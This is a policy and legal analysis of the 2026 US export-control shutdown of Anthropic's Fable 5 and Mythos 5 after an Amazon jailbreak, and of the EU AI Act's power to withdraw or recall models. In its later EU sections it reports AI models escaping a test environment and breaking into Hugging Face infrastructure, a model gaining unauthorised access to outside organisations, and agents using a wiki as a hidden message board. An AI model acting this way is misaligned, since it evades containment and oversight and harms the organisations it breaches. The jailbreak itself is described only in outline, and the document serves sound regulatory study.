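The government already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier quarrel over a Pentagon contract, in which Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. A second quarrel concerned Mythos, a model Anthropic had released in April. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more,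 reportedly including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House releases an executive order on voluntary cooperation over advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
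| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

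Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that the 90-minute deadline applied to the demand made by telephone. The letter took effect immediately.

The two sides disagree about the hours in between. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and claimed Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat. The source said executives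 were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, received no details of the flaw in the first call, and never refused to fix anything.

Much of both accounts could be true. A company that asks for evidence before withdrawing its newest product may look obstructive to officials who think the matter is urgent. In both accounts, Anthropic left the models running after the informal demand and took them down only when it had a legal order.

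### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the text. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models.

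Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Geo-blocking would not have helped, because an internet address does not indicate citizenship. A French engineer in California would have passed the same location check as an American colleague. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people in three days, and the company would have risked prosecution if it had given access to people the order barred.

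Officials may well have wanted a full shutdown from the start. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by revoking all access. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* said the focus on foreigners was probably a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available. Accounts of the telephone calls support this reading. Anthropic's side described a demand to take the models down, and an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get the company to pull its latest model.

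### How serious was the flaw?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. How dangerous this was depends on whether it gave attackers anything new.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. According to Transformer, an official also said that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.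 On that argument, even a temporary shutdown would help by giving defenders time.

Anthropic replied the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which the model's safeguards blocked only because the company had set them to refuse many harmless requests.

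Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

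The public evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing and had good reason to play down the flaw. The government has offered less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic reports that researchers from the centre tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the judgement of the department's own testers seems to weaken the case for an emergency, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

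The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model was available only to approved partners and already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave no new reason to withdraw it. Worries about who those partners were would explain it better. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the order to this concern. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much the jailbreak and the concerns about access each contributed.

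### Is using a model an export?

The Export Administration Regulations control what Americans may send abroad. The Commerce Department can tell a single company, by private letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These "is informed" letters avoid the delay of making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has never issued one nearly as broad as the Anthropic directive.

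The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. For example, an American firm that gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas counts as exporting them to China.

To apply these rules to Fable 5, the department had to claim that the model was a controlled item and that a user's access to it was an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both claims novel. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify one.

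The second claim is harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department itself said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that companies have relied on three of the department's advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, to treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

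The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But that concern would better justify restrictions on mass querying than a ban on all foreigners, including those who use the models for routine work.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained the information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers.

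The provisions cited in the letter were another problem. It relied partly on section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to concerns about foreign spies. Even so, a provision about military intelligence in those countries is an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Denmark. The letter also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

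Legal commentators disagree about how strong the order's legal basis is. Rozenshtein, writing before the text became public, found the framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model was integral to building and running its platform. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to suspend.

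### A private letter with no published standard

The government did not publish its order, but Bloomberg released the text four days after the shutdown. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public description of a jailbreak would teach people to use it, but that does not justify withholding the details from Anthropic, the one company that could fix the flaw.

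No one outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, who had tested Fable 5, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for controls on emerging technologies. At the July hearing, Kessler answered that an "is informed" letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

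Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only from the department that had just imposed the ban. There was no equivalent of Europe's cross-border check or Australia's review tribunal. Anthropic could also sue, but it had lost its main product on a Friday evening and couldn't wait months for a ruling.

Without published standards, it is also hard to show that an order is not a punishment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* that "politically unfavored actors" could suddenly have to pull models off the global market. Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The executive order of 2 June had stated that nothing in it authorised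 mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence.

An article in Lawfare instead criticised Anthropic, for brushing off the government's concerns. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models. Days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power, based on outside testing and with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to the order because there was no statutory process, and members of Congress have since proposed bills to create one.

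### What changed before the models returned

Lutnick first restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He said in a letter of 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place for them, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This restriction was far narrower than the first, and it was workable because Anthropic only had to check whether a customer was on the list. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls four days later.

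Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The underlying model was no less capable than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Anthropic also made promises to the government, including early access for official testers to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks this applies to, how much work a real attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. An agreed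 scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing about whether the flaw mattered and had no shared way to measure it.

The government kept its power to limit models. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to do so if they did not follow the voluntary process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework for that process in August but declined to publish it.

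### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The order worked very well as a takedown. The models went offline about nine hours after the first reported demand, whereas X took at least three weeks to restrict Grok's image editing effectively. Users could not get around the shutdown with a VPN, and no copies were circulating, because the weights had stayed with Anthropic and its cloud providers. The shutdown was also easy to reverse, and Fable 5 was back online the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

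But the danger had been public for three and a half days before the models went offline, and anyone who had used the jailbreak kept whatever they had got from it. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on Friday night could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 on Saturday morning, and the shutdown prevented almost nothing. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days while Anthropic built the fix could have prevented serious attacks if the jailbreak gave users Mythos-level abilities.

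The order's harms are easier to see. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 had to find a replacement overnight. Axios reported that losing the two models weakened allied countries' cyber defences, even though the order was meant to reduce hacking. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hurt the whole American AI industry, whose valuations depend on worldwide sales. The government has published very little evidence that the order's benefits outweighed these harms.

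### The same power against published weights

If Anthropic had let the public download Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter would have achieved far less. The export regulations generally exempt software that is already widely available. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that even Fable 5 might have qualified, although this is in tension with the other argument, that users never receive the software. The exemption applies much more naturally to weights that anyone can download.

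Model weights have their own entry in the export rules, 4E091, which the Biden administration created in January 2025. Some legal commentary says the Trump administration rescinded it, while Mayer Brown describes it as unenforced, as does Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The practical result in mid-2026 was the same either way. Reddie adds that open-weight models had escaped the entry's licence requirement anyway, because nobody can contain their distribution after release.

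The department would have a better chance just before a model's weights are published. Weights are the "actual technology item itself", as Rozenshtein puts it, so sending them abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a foreigner's prompt. A letter requiring a licence for worldwide export would in effect forbid an American developer to post the weights publicly, since foreigners could download them. The developer could still argue that the order violated freedom of speech.

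After publication, the department could try to narrow the exemption, then send letters to the developer and to American model hosts. The hosts can't sort visitors by nationality any better than Anthropic could, so they would probably delete the model for everyone. People would still have the copies they had already downloaded, as with the 3D-printed gun plans.

American export law has even less power over a model that a foreign company develops and publishes abroad. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, and it stayed available throughout the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline.

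## The European Union's power to withdraw or recall a model

The EU's AI Act includes a legal power designed for taking a dangerous general-purpose model off the market, which the US Commerce Department lacked in June. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine a developer that refuses. The only formal steps it is publicly known to have taken so far are requests for information.

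### Which models the power covers

The power applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models with about a billion parameters typically reach that figure, so the category includes many models far smaller than the leading ones.

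Developers have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the legal definition, which covers risks that come from highly advanced capabilities and could affect public health, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The developer must test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights.

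### The steps towards a recall

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with informal technical talks with developers. The Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* reproduce the Act's official text on the formal steps.

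| Step | When the Commission can take it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check whether a developer is complying, or to help the Commission's scientific panel | The Commission sets one in each request |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The Commission sets one for giving access |
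| Request for measures (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | At least 10 working days for the developer to respond first, except in urgent cases |
| Interim measures | An urgent risk of serious damage, and initial evidence of a breach | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including failure to carry out a requested measure | At least 21 days for the developer to answer preliminary findings |

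In an evaluation, the AI Office or independent experts test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the European Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the testers do.

Article 93 allows three kinds of measure. The Commission can ask a developer to meet its ordinary duties. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask for steps to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's supply, or to withdraw or recall the model. The article requires an evaluation for risk reduction but not for a recall, even though a recall is much more drastic. The Commission would still be unwise to request a recall without testing the model,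 because a court would probably ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.

A developer that fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet.

Before taking any of these steps except a fine or an interim measure, the AI Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end a case by promising to change their behaviour. A fix like Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 would suit such a settlement.

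A developer in Europe also has rights that Anthropic lacked in June. They come from an older law on product safety, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), and apply through an article reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to appeal. It must normally hear the company before acting. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

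Before fining a developer, the Commission must also send it the preliminary findings and, on request, give it access to the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer could also ask the EU courts to annul a withdrawal decision, but under the EU treaties the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

### Deadlines and interim measures

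No step has a deadline in hours. The Act and the procedural rules set periods in days, mostly to give the developer enough time rather than to speed up the process. These periods start on the next working day, so one triggered by a letter on a Friday evening, like the one Anthropic received, would not start until Monday.

Ten working days is two weeks, by which time a popular open-weight model may have hundreds of thousands of downloads.

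The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. Its procedural rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They allow interim measures against a developer, including keeping a model off the market. The developer has no right to be heard in advance in urgent cases, so the Commission could in principle order a shutdown on the day it learned of a danger.

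However, the Commission would need a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer could follow every rule and still release a model that turns out to be dangerous. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission could probably argue that leaving a serious danger in place is itself a breach. The duties for smaller models mostly concern documentation and copyright, so a breach would seldom be related to the danger. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

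The power also has an uncertain legal basis. It appears in the Commission's procedural rules but not in Article 93, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. Article 101, which lists the conduct the Commission can fine, does not mention interim measures either, so the Commission might have to present an interim shutdown as an Article 93 measure to make the threat of a fine credible.

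### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the office.

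By then the AI Office had a serious case to consider. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) describe in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

On 11 September, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before. Regnier was describing the law, though, and did not announce a plan to recall any model.

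On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent "requests for information" about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' report that the requests went to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face break-in, and to Anthropic, about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

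The news reports *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) called this step an investigation, while *Hugging-Face-Hack* (Stegmüller) called it a demand for information. The Commission's procedural rules treat requests for information and the opening of proceedings as separate acts, and allow it to investigate before it opens proceedings. Virkkunen described only requests for information. The AI Office was therefore investigating in the everyday sense, but she announced neither formal proceedings, which can lead to a fine, nor a request to withdraw a model.

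Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that an internal research model played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that the Act may apply to models a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, because they count a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU.

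Even if the Act applies, withdrawal would be a poor remedy for an internal model, because taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from running it in a laboratory. The Commission would do better to ask the developer to reduce the risk, for example by making the test environment more secure.

### How the Commission would learn of a danger

The power to withdraw or recall a model quickly is useful only if the authority hears about the danger quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but it sets no deadline in hours or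 days. The 2025 text of the voluntary code of practice, which most of the large developers have signed, allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

The larger gap is in the definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as a death, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm must already have happened. If a developer discovers that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the discovery alone would not be a serious incident. The Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the American order probably would not be one either, since Amazon's researchers only demonstrated it in a test. Bastians and Herbosch similarly think that future loss-of-control incidents may not be reportable, although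 they think the Hugging Face break-in was.

The public also can't tell how quickly companies report incidents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a separate incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. According to Cornelißen, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. If OpenAI reported it late, the AI Office could have lost weeks in which to act.

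The AI Office has other sources of information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The scientific panel can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk. It consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Tests like these seem more promising than incident reports for dangers such as biological weapons, where waiting for the first harm could be disastrous.

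### Fine-tunes below the threshold

Article 93 applies to a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Almost no cheap fine-tune comes close to this threshold. Developers commonly estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose that somebody fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words:

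6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

If training the original model took 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tune uses about 80,000 times less than that, so its creator would not become a provider. People can remove a model's refusals with even less computation.

The threshold makes sense for the Commission's purpose, because without it thousands of hobbyists and small companies might have to document every minor change to a model. But the amount of computation used to modify a model doesn't show how dangerous the result is. A large company could cross the threshold by teaching a model Finnish, while someone who trained the same model to write ransomware would stay far below it.

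If a dangerous fine-tune appeared on Hugging Face, the Commission would therefore have no clear addressee for an Article 93 request. It could turn to the developer of the original model, but that company did not upload the fine-tune and usually cannot delete it. Restricting the original would take away its lawful uses and leave the fine-tune online.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will always have to assess cases individually. It could argue that anyone who deliberately removes a powerful model's safeguards should count as a provider, regardless of how much computation they used. But that would contradict its published interpretation, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A better rule would keep small modifiers free of paperwork but make them subject to withdrawal requests if they created a serious danger. The EU's ban on nudify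 tools already comes close to this for one kind of harm, because it covers people who adapt a model for that purpose.

### What a recall could do about downloaded weights

The AI Act defines recall for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, but not for the models inside them. Recall of a system means any measure aimed at returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal aims only to stop further supply.

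For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are almost the same, since the provider can both stop supply and disable the model by switching it off. A recall might also cover copies that the provider has installed on customers' own computers.

To withdraw a model whose weights have been published, the developer would delete its download pages. To attempt a recall, it could also announce the danger, contact the business users it knows of, ask model hosts to delete copies and offer a safer version. A bank that had built a customer service tool on the model would probably comply with the recall. But nobody could check whether a private user had deleted the file, and the developer could not disable it remotely.

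People have less reason to comply with a model recall than with a product recall. The owner of a faulty heater is usually the person it might burn, but a dangerous model mostly threatens other people, and someone who wants to use it for an attack has a strong reason to keep it.

An anonymous uploader is even harder to deal with, because the Commission can't send a request to someone it can't identify, or fine them. The uploader may also fall outside the rules, because the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A hobbyist who shares a file for fun could argue that this is not commercial.

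A foreign company is at least identifiable. The Act applies to developers outside the EU that put models on the EU market, and a developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU. A Chinese developer with European customers might well obey a withdrawal request to protect its business. A developer with no customers or assets in Europe could ignore both the request and the fine. Even a developer that obeyed could keep offering the model for download elsewhere, since the power covers only the EU market.

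Article 93 gives the Commission no direct power over a model host that only stores someone else's model. An authority would have to use an order or notice under the Digital Services Act and show that the model was illegal.

### Judging the risk of a product

For systemic-risk models from known developers, the power to recall works better than a takedown order. To issue a takedown order, an authority has to find an illegal item, but a dangerous model may be legal. Under Article 93, the Commission can consider whether the model itself creates an unacceptable risk, without having to list every dangerous answer. It can also request a better safeguard instead of a shutdown.

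Withdrawing or recalling a model requires much more evidence than removing a video. An eSafety official can watch an eleven-second video and decide the same day whether it is class 1 material. To show that a model makes a biological attack substantially easier, the AI Office has to design tests, compare the model's help with what is available elsewhere and anticipate the developer's objections. The developer usually knows the model far better and may dispute every result, as Anthropic did in June.

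The AI Office has few staff for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph adds that very few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

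Political pressure could slow the Commission further. Soares reports that after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Withdrawing a leading American model would provoke a much bigger quarrel. Researchers and civil-society groups have urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

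The slow process guards against mistaken withdrawals, which would cut off many businesses and individuals from a tool they use every day. A company should therefore normally get reasons and a hearing first. In an emergency, the Commission can order an interim shutdown of a hosted model and hold the hearing afterward, because a mistake is easy to undo. If a model's weights are published, users could keep downloading them while the Commission gathered evidence, so the Commission would do better to act before release.

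### Blocking a model before release

The Act gives the Commission some opportunity to stop a model before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the developer can learn this well before release. The interim power also extends to "preventing" a model from reaching the market. But developers do not need approval to release a model, and the Commission would need initial evidence of a breach to stop a release.

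Some members of the US Congress want to go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals pending in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None has become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This suits open-weight models especially well, because the regulator would decide while the developer still had the only copies. It would also delay harmless models, and it could not bind a developer that publishes abroad and ignores American law.

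Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block models without setting binding federal safety standards. Companies might then have to guess what standard a model must meet, as Anthropic did in June.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might learn of a danger weeks before the company had to report an incident under European rules, and could test a model's weights before the public could download them. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.
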